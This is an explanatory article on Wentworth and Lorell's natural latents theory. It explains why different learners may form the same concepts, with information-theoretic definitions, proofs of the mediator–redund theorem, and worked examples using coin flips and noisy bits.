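# Why different learners may form the same concepts: the minimality and maximality arguments

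## The question, and the ideas needed to state it

The minimality and maximality arguments are two proposed explanations for why different learners tend to form the same concepts. A learner is anything that builds a model of its surroundings from data: a child, an animal brain, an artificial neural network. Roughly, a system with little room to store or pass on information should keep only the smallest variable that links the parts of what it observes, while a system that must avoid depending on any single input should track the largest variable repeated across all its inputs. In favourable cases these are the same variable, which would give learners with little else in common a reason to arrive at it. The arguments come from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), and David Lorell. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025)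 covers the arguments in a single paragraph at the end, and its theorems answer a narrower question.

### Same predictions, different variables

Two models can assign the same probability to every possible observation and still contain quite different variables, so a learner's correct predictions do not show how it arrived at them. Wentworth and Lorell credit this problem of indeterminacy to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, citing his *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975). Quine wrote there, "Surely there are alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways," but he did not argue for the claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out.

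Quine's considered position was more guarded, because some apparent rivals are the same theory in different words. Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, discusses an atomic theory in which the words "electron" and "proton" are swapped. The swap changes no predictions, and Quine counted such pairs as a single theory because a simple dictionary turns each version into the other. A troubling rival would be one that no dictionary could turn into the original theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he considered it "an open question" whether a complete theory of the world must have such a rival. His famous rabbit example supports a separate thesis about translation, that a foreign sentence might be translated as a remark about a rabbit or about undetached rabbit parts without changing what the sentence as a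 whole conveys. He did not conclude that people fail to understand one another, since he judged communication by how smoothly conversation runs, which is often the case.

Inside a model, a variable with values 0 and 1 carries the same information as a copy with the digits exchanged, so the two should count as one concept. Learners with equal predictions could differ more deeply than that, and we need to explain why they do not. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth gave the extreme case of a system that encrypts all its inputs and decrypts all its outputs. Its behaviour could be optimal while its interior looked like noise. He inferred that optimal behaviour alone cannot account for shared concepts, so he looked to robustness, meaning strategies that still work when the data change a little and solutions that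 survive small changes in a system's parameters.

Yet people do seem to share concepts, and the standard example is how easily they learn words. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a post of March 2024, calculates how hard this should be. A one-megabyte image is eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 such images, and 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort them into "dog" and "not dog". Singling out one arbitrary sorting would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples, but people need only between one and five. They must therefore do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. This is a good argument that learners bring a short list of candidates to language, but a weaker one that very different learners would bring the same list, because people also share a basic brain structure and much of their upbringing.

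Evidence from machines is more directly relevant. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2023 study that found human-interpretable features in language models, the practice of merging neural networks, and the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024) that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. They call the evidence as a whole ample and say convergence is the default outcome "to at least a large extent". A few citations are weak support for so broad a claim. But even if convergence is not the default, any substantial overlap needs explaining if learners can make equal predictions without it.

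### Measuring information: a running example

S, A and B are three independent fair coin flips, each with value 0 or 1. One instrument reports X1 = (S, A) and another reports X2 = (S, B). The two reports share their first digit, and their second digits are independent.

X1 and X2 are the **observables**, the parts of the data that learners predict. A **latent variable**, or latent, is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observables, and is usually written Λ. *Natural Latents: The Math*, a December 2023 post, defines a latent entirely by a rule that gives the probability of each of its values for each possible observation. The learners agree on the probabilities of the observations, so only their rules may differ. A variable can count as a latent even if its value is easy to find from the observables, as with S, which anyone can read off either report.

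**Entropy**, written H, is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is the sum of p × log2(1/p). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. X1 consists of two fair flips, so H(X1) = 2 bits. Conditional entropy, written H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. X2 reveals S but not A, so H(X1 | X2) = 1 bit. When H(Y | X) is zero, X determines Y, meaning that Y is a function of X.

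**Mutual information**, written I, is the number of bits that one variable tells about another:

I(X1; X2) = H(X1) − H(X1 | X2) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

That bit is S.

Two variables are **independent** when the probability of any pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities, and **conditionally independent** given Λ when this holds for each fixed value of Λ. The reports are not independent, because each is (0, 0) with probability 1/4, but both are (0, 0) with probability 1/8 rather than 1/16. They are conditionally independent given S. When S = 0, for example, each report is (0, 0) with probability 1/2, and both are (0, 0) with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

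The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how much an assumed distribution Q differs from the true distribution P. It is the average, under P, of log2(P/Q), and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose we wrongly assume that X1 and X2 are independent. Eight pairs of reports can occur, each with probability 1/8, but under this assumption each would have probability 1/16. The ratio P/Q is 2 for every pair that can occur, so the divergence is 1 bit. This equals the mutual information between X1 and X2, because mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that assumes independence.

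### Mediators, redunds and natural latents

A **mediator** is a latent that makes the observables independent of each other once its value is known. It therefore accounts for all the dependence between them. In Wentworth and Lorell's stock example, the observables are many rolls of a die of unknown bias. The bias is the mediator, because earlier rolls don't help predict later ones once the bias is known.

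A **redund** is a latent that can be worked out from each observable alone. If the observables are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is a redund to the extent that it can be worked out from any one patch.

A latent that is both is a **natural latent**. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observables are well-separated chunks of the gas. Any one chunk is enough to give a good estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of the chunks are very nearly independent.

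Real cases seldom satisfy the conditions exactly, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. The **mediation error** is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of the latent and the observables and the distribution that would hold if the latent mediated perfectly. For two observables, it equals I(X1; X2 | Λ), the information they still share when Λ is known. The **redundancy error** is the largest of the conditional entropies H(Λ | X1), H(Λ | X2) and so on, which is the uncertainty about the latent that remains when only the least informative observable is known. The errors for the two reports are as follows.

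| Latent | Entropy (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 1 | 0 | redund, not a mediator |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | natural latent |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| X1 = (S, A) | 2 | 0 | 1 | mediator, not a redund |
| (S, A, B) | 3 | 0 | 1 | mediator, not a redund |

X1 trivially mediates between the observables, even though it is one of them. Once X1 is known, no uncertainty about it remains, so it cannot vary together with X2. A constant is also trivially a redund, because anyone can work out its value from any observable.

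These cases give a simple example of Quine's problem. Suppose Alice's model uses X1 as its latent. It draws two random digits for X1, copies the first into X2 and draws a new second digit for X2. Bob's model does the reverse, with X2 as its latent. Both models give each of the eight possible pairs of reports probability 1/8, so no observation could favour one over the other, and both latents mediate. But Alice's latent contains A, which is independent of Bob's latent, and Bob's contains B, which is independent of Alice's. Neither latent is a function of the other, so they cannot be fully translated into each other. A third model, whose latent is S, makes the same predictions, and its latent is a function of Alice's and also a function of Bob's.

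S therefore has two further properties. **Minimality** means that every other mediator determines the latent, so none contains less information. **Maximality** means that the latent determines every other redund, so none contains more information. Wentworth and Lorell prove that every natural latent has both properties, though not every set of observables has a natural latent.

The March 2024 post has a more visual version of the same structure. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She sends Bob a copy with the purple lines erased, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines represent S, and Alice's and Bob's purple lines represent A and B.

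With more than two observables, redundancy can be strong or weak. A latent is strongly redundant if it can be recovered from any single observable, and weakly redundant if it can be recovered from the remaining observables when any one is left out. For example, the bias of a die rolled a thousand times is weakly but not strongly redundant, because any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, while a single roll gives hardly any information about it. With two observables, as in the running example, the two requirements are the same.

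### The two arguments

The minimality argument concerns systems that must predict some observables from others but can pass only a limited amount of information through some stage. Since the natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, Wentworth and Lorell expect such systems often to represent it as an intermediate step. In the story of the two drawings, Carol watches Alice draw and will later have to answer questions about Bob's picture, without knowing in advance which ones. Her memory is limited, so she does best to remember only the green lines. If she forgets one, she may get an answer wrong, while remembering a purple line takes up room without helping her. In the notation of the example, a learner that sees X1 and must predict X2 through a one-bit channel should send S.

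The maximality argument instead starts with systems that must reason without depending on any single input, which may be missing, corrupted or peculiar to one occasion. Wentworth and Lorell expect such systems often to track the natural latent, because it is the largest variable repeated across the inputs. Robustness alone does not explain this, since a constant is as robust as a variable can be. The earlier version of the argument, in *The Concepts*, adds the requirement that the variable be informative. Its example is two people who have never met the same dogs but must still agree on what "dog" refers to. The referent has to be something either of them could estimate from the dogs they happened to see, and it should be as informative as that requirement allows. Where a natural latent exists, it is the variable that meets both requirements.

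Wentworth and Lorell offer both arguments as intuition, not as theorems. They say that the convergence of minds "wasn't the main focus" of the paper, and that one should "intuitively expect" systems to "often tend to" behave this way. They prove a relation between variables: if one latent mediates and another is a redund, the mediator determines the redund. That result does not involve memory, training or robustness. Applying it to learners requires further premises about what the learner is under pressure to do, and about whether its training finds the economical solution.

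*The Concepts* leaves open the research question of why people organise their thinking around the general properties of dogs. Limited memory does not explain it, because these properties, taken to include the consensus genome at about 1.2 gigabytes, contain far too much information for anybody to remember and are not open to casual inspection. The post also concedes that the explanation based on words has "a lot of sketchiness", above all because it seems to define "dog" using a collection of dogs that somebody has already picked out.

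### Where the idea comes from

The arguments grew out of a research programme that Wentworth set out in April 2021 in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. The hypothesis was that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural", meaning that they reflect the structure of the physical world rather than the peculiarities of human minds. Wentworth presented it as something to test, and hoped eventually to have an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in any environment. By the time of the AXRP interview, he had divided the hypothesis into three parts: many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions; these are mostly the ones people use; and they consist mostly of information that remains relevant far from its source. He had a result for the third part, the telephone theorem, which holds that information can matter at a great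 distance only if it is almost perfectly conserved as it is passed along. He said that the mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review of the programme by other researchers, gives formal proofs of several of its results and criticises its progress to date. It also separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that one particular mathematical description, in terms of redundant information, captures what those abstractions are. This distinction is still useful because either claim could be true without the other.

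*The Math* introduced natural latents as two conditions on a single variable. Its main advance over the earlier work was that its results still held when the conditions were only approximately met. Its redundancy condition was looser than the one above, requiring only that X1 and X2 give the same information about the latent, so the latent could include some randomness that neither observable determines. The 2025 paper requires each observable to determine the latent, exactly or nearly, which more cleanly guarantees that one learner's latent is a function of another's. Wentworth and Lorell at first believed they had proved that this change lost no generality, because wherever an approximate latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. According to an update in the forum edition of *Natural Latents*, that proof had a fatal flaw, and the problem is still open.

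## How two different explanations of the same data are forced to agree

In the running example, Alice's latent X1 and Bob's latent X2 cannot be fully translated into each other, but both contain S, as does every other mediator between the two reports. This follows from a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell call "Mediator Determines Redund": if one latent mediates between the observables and another is a redund over them, the first determines the second. The theorem holds even when the two latents belong to different models, built by learners that have had no contact. Minimality, maximality and the guarantee of translation between learners all follow from it in a few lines.

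### The exact case

In *The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell compare a mediator to a pipe between two observables. Information can pass from one observable to the other only through the pipe. A redund is something one can learn at either end, so it must have gone through the pipe, and one can learn it there too. For example, one can tell from either of two well-separated chunks of a gas whether the temperature is above 50 °C, so this fact is a redund. The chunks are independent given the gas's pressure and temperature, so these together are a mediator, and they determine whether the temperature is above 50 °C.

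The proof starts from the fact that R is a redund, so some function f1 computes it from X1 and some function f2 computes it from X2. In the running example, both functions return the first digit of a report. For any fixed value of M, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent, because each depends on only one of the observables. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are also always equal, because both equal R.

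Take any value r, and let p be the probability, for this value of M, that f1(X1) equals r. Because the two functions always agree, p is also the probability that f2(X2) equals r, and the probability that both do. Because they are independent, the probability that both equal r is p × p. Hence

p = p × p,

so p is either 0 or 1. The probabilities of all the possible values add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1. R is therefore constant once M is fixed, which means that R is a function of M.

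The argument does not apply to a latent that does not mediate, such as A. Given A, both reports begin with 0 half of the time, but this would happen only a quarter of the time if they were independent given A. A therefore need not determine S, and in fact it does not.

The exact result has a stronger classical version, which concerns the Gács–Körner common part of two variables X1 and X2. The common part is the largest variable that one can compute from either of them alone, and so the largest redund. The maximal correlation of X1 and X2 is the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. *On Conditional Correlations* (2018) proves that a latent determines the common part if the maximal correlation given the latent is below 1. This condition is much weaker than mediation, which requires a maximal correlation of 0. A latent can therefore leave much of the dependence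 between X1 and X2 unexplained and still determine every exact redund.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

In practice a mediator usually leaves some dependence unexplained, and a redund leaves some doubt about its value. The theorem then takes the form

H(R | M) ≤ mediation error of M + 2 × redundancy error of R.

If both errors are small, little uncertainty about R remains for someone who knows M.

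The derivation uses two facts. The first is that extra knowledge never increases the average uncertainty about a variable. The second is the chain rule for mutual information: I(U, V; W) = I(V; W) + I(U; W | V). The information that U and V together provide about W equals the information V provides plus what U adds once V is known.

Start by splitting the uncertainty about R into two parts:

H(R | M) = I(R; X1 | M) + H(R | M, X1).

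The first part is the uncertainty about R that X1 would remove, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain. The second part is at most H(R | X1), because knowing M as well as X1 cannot increase the uncertainty about R, and H(R | X1) is at most the redundancy error.

The first part takes one more step. R alone cannot reveal more about X1 than R and X2 reveal together, so the chain rule gives

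I(R; X1 | M) ≤ I(R, X2; X1 | M) = I(X2; X1 | M) + I(R; X1 | M, X2).

The term I(X2; X1 | M) is the mediation error. The last term is at most H(R | M, X2), because nothing can remove more uncertainty about R than remains given M and X2. H(R | M, X2) is at most H(R | X2), which is at most the redundancy error. Adding the three pieces gives the bound, and setting both errors to zero recovers the exact theorem.

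We cannot lower the bound's factor of 2 on the redundancy error in general. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips and R is the pair of them. Because the flips are independent, a constant mediates between them without error. Knowing either flip leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about R, so the redundancy error is 1 bit. Knowing only the constant leaves 2 bits, exactly what the bound allows. If we replace the fair coins with heavily biased ones, the errors can be as small as we like and the factor of 2 remains.

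The inequality is not new. Matveev and Romashchenko (2025), in *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality*, give a slightly sharper form as a well-known one:

H(R | M) ≤ H(R | X1, M) + H(R | X2, M) + I(X1; X2 | M).

They class it as a Shannon-type inequality, which means it follows from a few elementary properties of entropy. Wentworth and Lorell's contribution is to apply such a relation to the latents of two different learners.

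Wentworth and Lorell instead prove the bound with diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly. They start with a diagram with arrows from M to X1 and X2, whose error is the mediation error. They then attach one copy of R to X1 and another to X2, and each attachment adds at most the redundancy error. In the resulting diagram, M lies between the two copies of R. These copies can be independent given M only if M determines R, and the diagram's error is exactly H(R | M).

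The strict definition of a redund removes the need to assume that M and R are related only through the observables. Wentworth and Lorell needed that assumption in *The Math* because their looser definition requires only that X1 and X2 give the same information about R. Suppose that M contains a random digit unconnected with the observables, and that R records whether this digit matches a particular digit of X1. Neither observable alone reveals anything about R, so both give the same information about it, namely none. But anyone who knows both M and R can work out the digit of X1, so the two latents together hold information about the observables that M alone lacks. The strict definition excludes this case because it requires each observable to reveal the value of R.

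With more than two observables, the theorem needs only two that are each enough to recover R. It also holds exactly when R is weakly redundant, meaning that it can be recovered when any single observable is missing. Given M, the observables vary independently, so changing one at a time can turn any possible combination of their values into any other. Each change leaves R the same because the other observables already determine it, so R is the same for every combination. The approximate version for weakly redundant latents is less satisfactory because its error bound grows with the number of observables. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two large observables. Each half gives a good estimate of the die's bias, so the two-observable bound applies.

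### Two batches of a thousand flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median result, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The observables are the two batches, M is the coin's bias, and R is the median of the first batch.

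The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, but the second batch determines the first's median only approximately, because a nearly fair coin may land mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. The redundancy error is therefore the average uncertainty about the first batch's median after seeing only the second batch.

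The calculation needs only the number of heads in each batch, since the order of the flips carries no information about the bias. Before any flips, each count from 0 to 1,000 has the same probability, 1/1001. For each count in the second batch, a standard formula gives the probability of each count in the first. Adding up the probabilities on either side of 500 then gives the probability of each median. Wentworth and Lorell's script does this over all 1,001 × 1,001 pairs of counts and computes an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits.

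A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure. The median is very uncertain only when the bias is close to one half, where the uncertainty is about 1 bit. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so this uncertain region covers about 0.06 of the range of possible biases, and the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits.

The bound is then 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so someone who knows the coin's true bias is, on average, at most about 0.12 bits uncertain about the median of the first batch. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to reduce this bound to 0.058 bits. The derivation above gives the smaller bound if we keep H(R | X1) and H(R | X2) separate, because H(R | X1) is zero.

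The true figure is even lower, about 0.041 bits by a normal approximation. The second batch predicts the first less well than the bias does, because the second batch has random variation of its own. This doubles the variance of the prediction and so widens the doubtful region by a factor of √2, the ratio of 0.058 to 0.041. The two medians disagree just under 2 per cent of the time.

Neither latent in this example is natural. The bias mediates, but no batch reveals it exactly. The median is nearly a redund, but it is a poor mediator because, by the same approximation, it accounts for only about 0.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information the two batches share. The theorem still applies to the pair, because it requires only that one latent be a mediator and the other a redund.

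### One variable at both extremes

Suppose a latent Λ is both a mediator and a redund. By the theorem, every other mediator determines Λ because Λ is a redund (minimality), and Λ determines every other redund because it is a mediator (maximality).

In the running example, X1, X2 and (S, A, B) each determine S, and no mediator can have less than the 1 bit of entropy in S. A redund cannot depend on A, because X2 does not reveal A, or on B, because X1 does not reveal B. The only redunds are therefore S, its relabellings and constants, all of which S determines.

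Two chunks of a gas have many possible mediators and redunds. A mediator must contain everything the chunks share, but it may also contain any amount of extra information. Wentworth and Lorell point out in *The Math* that it could consist of the pressure, the temperature and the result of an unrelated die roll, or of the complete microscopic state of one chunk. A redund can contain only what each chunk reveals by itself, and it may leave out as much of that as one likes. It could be a single bit recording whether the temperature is above 100 °C. Pressure and temperature together lie between these extremes.

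Uniqueness follows from the same theorem. If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same observables, Λ mediates and Λ′ is a redund, so Λ determines Λ′. Λ′ also mediates and Λ is also a redund, so Λ′ determines Λ. Each value of one therefore corresponds to exactly one value of the other, and the two differ only in their labels. In the running example, 1 − S is also a natural latent, but it only relabels S.

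Approximate natural latents are approximately unique. Suppose the second instrument misreads S one time in a hundred and reports X2 = (S′, B), where S′ is its reading of S. One learner might use S as its latent and another S′. Both latents mediate exactly, and both have a redundancy error of 0.08 bits, the entropy of an event with 1 per cent probability. Neither can leave more than 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the other, by the bound. In fact each leaves 0.08 bits, and the two learners' latents agree 99 times in a hundred.

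A minimal mediator is always natural, but a maximal redund may not be. If every other mediator determines a mediator, then X1 and X2 each determine it, because they are mediators themselves, and so it is also a redund. A largest redund need not mediate, as Wentworth and Lorell show with the example of only two flips of a coin of unknown bias. The flips are correlated because each is evidence about the bias. But every combination of heads and tails is possible, so only a constant can be determined both from the first flip alone and from the second alone. The largest redund is therefore a constant, which explains none of the correlation.

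The smallest mediator and the largest redund are each unique up to relabelling whenever that one exists, even if no natural latent exists. For smallest mediators, *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* gives a one-line argument that every mediator determines a smallest mediator, so any two smallest mediators determine each other. For largest redunds, *A Classical Analog to Entanglement Reversibility* (2015) proves uniqueness by sorting the values of the two observables into matching blocks, so that either observable alone reveals which block has occurred. The finest such sorting is unique except for the names of the blocks. In the running example it has two blocks, one for reports beginning with 0 and one for reports beginning with 1.

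The maximality argument therefore depends on whether a natural latent exists. If none does, a learner could track the largest redund perfectly and still have a variable too small to explain how its observations are related.

### Translation between two learners

The theorem on translation concerns what one learner can know about another without inspecting it. Alice has a model with a latent ΛA, and Bob has a model with a latent ΛB. Alice wants a guarantee that ΛA is a function of ΛB, whatever latent Bob happens to use. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions:

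- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, X1 and X2, meaning that their models give every pair of values the same probability.
- Each latent mediates between X1 and X2 in its owner's model.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if ΛA is a natural latent over X1 and X2. The learners must agree on how to separate these two observables, even if they disagree about everything else.

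We can compare the latents only because we assume that the two models make the same predictions. The proof requires ΛA and ΛB to be in a single probability distribution, but they belong to separate models. Since both models give the same distribution over the observables, we can build the joint distribution by drawing a pair of observations from it, then drawing Alice's latent by her rule and Bob's by his. If the predictions differed, there would be no shared distribution to draw from, so even small differences need separate treatment.

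The second assumption rules out some models that would let Bob predict perfectly. For example, he could use a table listing the probability of every pair of reports, with a constant as its only latent, and nothing in that latent would correspond to S. Wentworth and Lorell justify the assumption by arguing that people who build generative models typically want the latents to explain how the observables are related. That is reasonable for a scientist choosing a model, but whether a trained network satisfies the assumption would need to be checked.

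The sufficiency result restates the minimality result. If Alice's latent ΛA is natural, it is a redund. Bob's latent mediates, so it determines Alice's. In the approximate case, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most Bob's mediation error plus twice Alice's redundancy error. Alice's mediation error does not appear because a redund of hers would be translatable even if it explained nothing.

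To prove necessity, suppose Alice's guarantee holds, so that ΛA is a function of every latent Bob is allowed to use. Bob may use X1 or X2 as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so ΛA must be a function of each. That makes ΛA a redund, and since it also mediates by assumption, it is natural. The argument also works approximately. If the guarantee allows at most some small number of bits of uncertainty, the same two choices show that Alice's redundancy error is at most that number.

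This half of the theorem needs the assumption that Alice's own latent mediates. Without it, as a commenter on the forum edition of Wentworth and Lorell's paper points out, Alice could guarantee translation by choosing a constant latent, which carries no information, because every latent determines a constant.

In the running example, Alice's latent X1 mediates but is not a redund, and translation fails when Bob chooses X2. If Alice had chosen S instead, translation would have been guaranteed.

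Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents are the only ones that guarantee translation "absent further constraints". Their proof allows Bob to store a complete copy of one observation, which may be unlikely in practice. If Alice knew that Bob had too little memory for such a copy, or that he had learned in much the same way as she had, some of her other latents might be translatable too.

They also apply the theorem to successive scientific theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain all the interactions between those parts. If the old theory's concepts are natural latents over the two parts, they will be functions of the new theory's latents, whatever those are. A scientist could therefore check whether a concept is likely to survive a change of theory before the new theory exists. The check is only as reliable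 as the old theory's predictions, and it applies only to new theories whose latents explain all those interactions.

### Limits of the guarantee

Bob's latent determines Alice's, but hers need not determine his, which may contain far more information. If Alice describes two chunks of gas by their pressure and temperature, Bob could use the complete history of every molecule in the region between them. The chunks are also independent given this history, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that it must approximately determine the pressure and temperature. Bob would have Alice's concept only in the sense that someone skilled and patient enough could calculate it from his data. For the two learners to have the same variable, Bob's latent would also have to be natural.

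The theorem also doesn't imply anything about how Bob encodes Alice's latent. Suppose his latent contains the same information as X2 = (S, B), but he stores it as two digits. The first is B, and the second is 0 if S and B are equal and 1 if they differ. Together the digits determine S, but each is independent of S, so a researcher who examined them one at a time would not find it. With more digits and a more elaborate code, the function that recovers S could be too hard for anyone to find or compute, as in Wentworth's case of the system that encrypts its inputs. H(ΛA | ΛB) would still be zero, because entropy measures what one could work out in principle, regardless of the effort.

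Researchers usually search neural networks for a concept using simple tools, such as a single unit or a weighted sum of many units. Finding it this way would show that the network encodes the concept simply, which the theorem does not predict, so failing to find it would not contradict the theorem.

Learners with equivalent latents still have to discover the equivalence. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should use words for natural latents, since these are translatable in principle. But they acknowledge that the agents "still need to do the hard work" of matching words to latents and to the parts of the world they describe.

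## When such a shared variable exists, exactly or approximately

Minimality, maximality and guaranteed translation all presuppose that the observables have a natural latent. Exact natural latents are rare. In the running example, none exists if either instrument can misread S. Approximate ones are more common, but their errors mean little until we compare them with how much information the observables share.

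### The exact condition

If Λ is a redund over X1 and X2, some functions f1 and f2 satisfy f1(X1) = f2(X2) = Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call such an equation a deterministic constraint between the observables, because it holds with probability 1. If Λ is also a mediator, the observables are independent given the value of the constraint. Conversely, the value of any deterministic constraint between X1 and X2 is a redund, and it is also a mediator if the observables are independent given that value. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them.

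In the running example, the constraint is that the two reports have the same first digit, and S is that digit. A table of the probabilities of all sixteen pairs of reports shows both halves of the condition.

| | X2 = 00 | X2 = 01 | X2 = 10 | X2 = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

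The possible pairs form two blocks. Every entry outside the blocks is zero, so we can tell from either report alone which block has occurred, which makes S a redund. Within each block, the row and column are independent, so S mediates. If the second digits A and B tended to agree, the zeros would stay where they are, so S would still be a redund, but the entries within each block would be uneven. The reports would then be dependent even given S, and no exact natural latent would exist.

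Two extreme cases satisfy the condition. If the observables are independent, the whole table is one block and a constant is the natural latent. If each observable determines the other, each value has its own block and X1 is the natural latent.

For any finite table, we can find the natural latent, or show that there is none, by drawing a graph. We draw one point for each value of X1 and one for each value of X2, and join two points with a line if the two values can occur together. A redund can be computed from either observable, so it must have the same value at both ends of every line. It must therefore have the same value throughout each connected component, which is a set of all the points that can be reached from one another along the lines. The name of the component is itself a redund, so it is the largest one. It is the natural latent if X1 and X2 are independent within each component,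 and otherwise there is none. The graph of the running example has eight points, eight lines and two components.

If every pair of values can occur, the graph has only one component, so every redund is a constant. An exact natural latent then exists only if the observables are independent. Wentworth and Lorell note this in *The Math*, where they call probabilities of zero "extremely load-bearing". Such probabilities are rare in measured data, because almost any instrument can occasionally give almost any reading.

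### Three measures of what two observables share

Information theorists have studied the two halves of this condition since the 1970s. The Gács–Körner common information, K, is the entropy of the largest redund, which is the name of the connected component. Wyner's common information, C, is the smallest possible value of I(X1, X2; U), the information U carries about the observables, when U is an exact mediator. Including an unrelated die roll in U would not increase this value.

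Mutual information lies between the two:

K ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ C.

Wyner gave this result in 1975. *Mutual Information Bounds for Lossy Common Information* (de Andrade, 2025) extends it to cases where one needs to recover the observables only approximately. Gács and Körner's 1973 paper was titled *Common information is far less than mutual information*.

The sizes of the two gaps have a direct meaning for natural latents. Let V be the largest redund. Because X1 determines V, the chain rule gives I(X1; X2) = I(V; X2) + I(X1; X2 | V). Because X2 also determines V, the first term is the entropy of V, which is K. Hence

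I(X1; X2) − K = I(X1; X2 | V),

and the lower gap is exactly the mediation error of the largest redund.

For the upper gap, let U be the mediator that carries the least information. Applying the chain rule twice, and using the fact that U mediates, gives

C − I(X1; X2) = I(U; X1 | X2) + I(U; X2 | X1).

Each term on the right is the information one observable adds about U when we already know the other. These terms are the errors for the looser redundancy condition of *The Math*, so we call them the loose redundancy errors.

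If an exact natural latent exists, K, the mutual information and C are all equal. The latent is a redund, so K is at least its entropy, and it is a mediator, so C is at most its entropy. Since the mutual information lies between K and C, all three equal the latent's entropy. Conversely, if K equals the mutual information, the largest redund has no mediation error and is therefore natural. By de Andrade's condition, the three measures are equal when each observable consists of a common part W and a remainder, and W accounts for all the dependence between the observables. The reports (S, A) and (S, B) have this form, with S as the common part, and all three measures equal 1 bit.

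### Two bits that disagree once in a hundred

Now let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. This is the faulty instrument from the previous section without its private digits. All four pairs of values are possible, so the graph has one component and K = 0.

Each bit leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the other, as with the two readings of S, so their mutual information is 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits.

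For Wyner's measure, we need a mediator. We can use a fair coin toss U, with X1 and X2 as copies of it that are each independently wrong with probability 0.5025 per cent. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.005025 × 0.994975, or 1 per cent, as required. The pair has an entropy of 1.081 bits. Given U, each bit has an entropy of 0.046 bits, so U carries 1.081 − 2 × 0.046 = 0.990 bits about the pair. Wyner proved that no exact mediator can carry less.

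The same calculation works at any rate of disagreement. The last column of the table is for a learner that uses X1 as its latent.

| How often the bits disagree | K (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | C (bits) | Redundancy error of X1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 | 0.469 |
| One time in three | 0 | 0.082 | 0.430 | 0.918 |
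| Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

K falls from 1 bit to zero as soon as the two bits can disagree, however rarely, while the other measures change gradually. At 1 per cent disagreement, there is no longer an exact natural latent, but for most purposes the bits still have a shared variable. X1 mediates exactly, as any observable does, and its redundancy error is only 0.081 bits. U is slightly better, because seeing either bit leaves only 0.046 bits of uncertainty about it. A learner using U and one using X1 would agree 99.5 per cent of the time.

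At 10 per cent, the choice is much less attractive. X1 has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, a constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, and even U has a redundancy error of 0.298 bits. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* describes the general pattern. A latent no larger than the largest redund can grow without redundancy error, and one larger than the smallest mediator can shrink without mediation error. Between the two sizes, reducing one error increases the other. A good approximate natural latent exists when this range is narrow.

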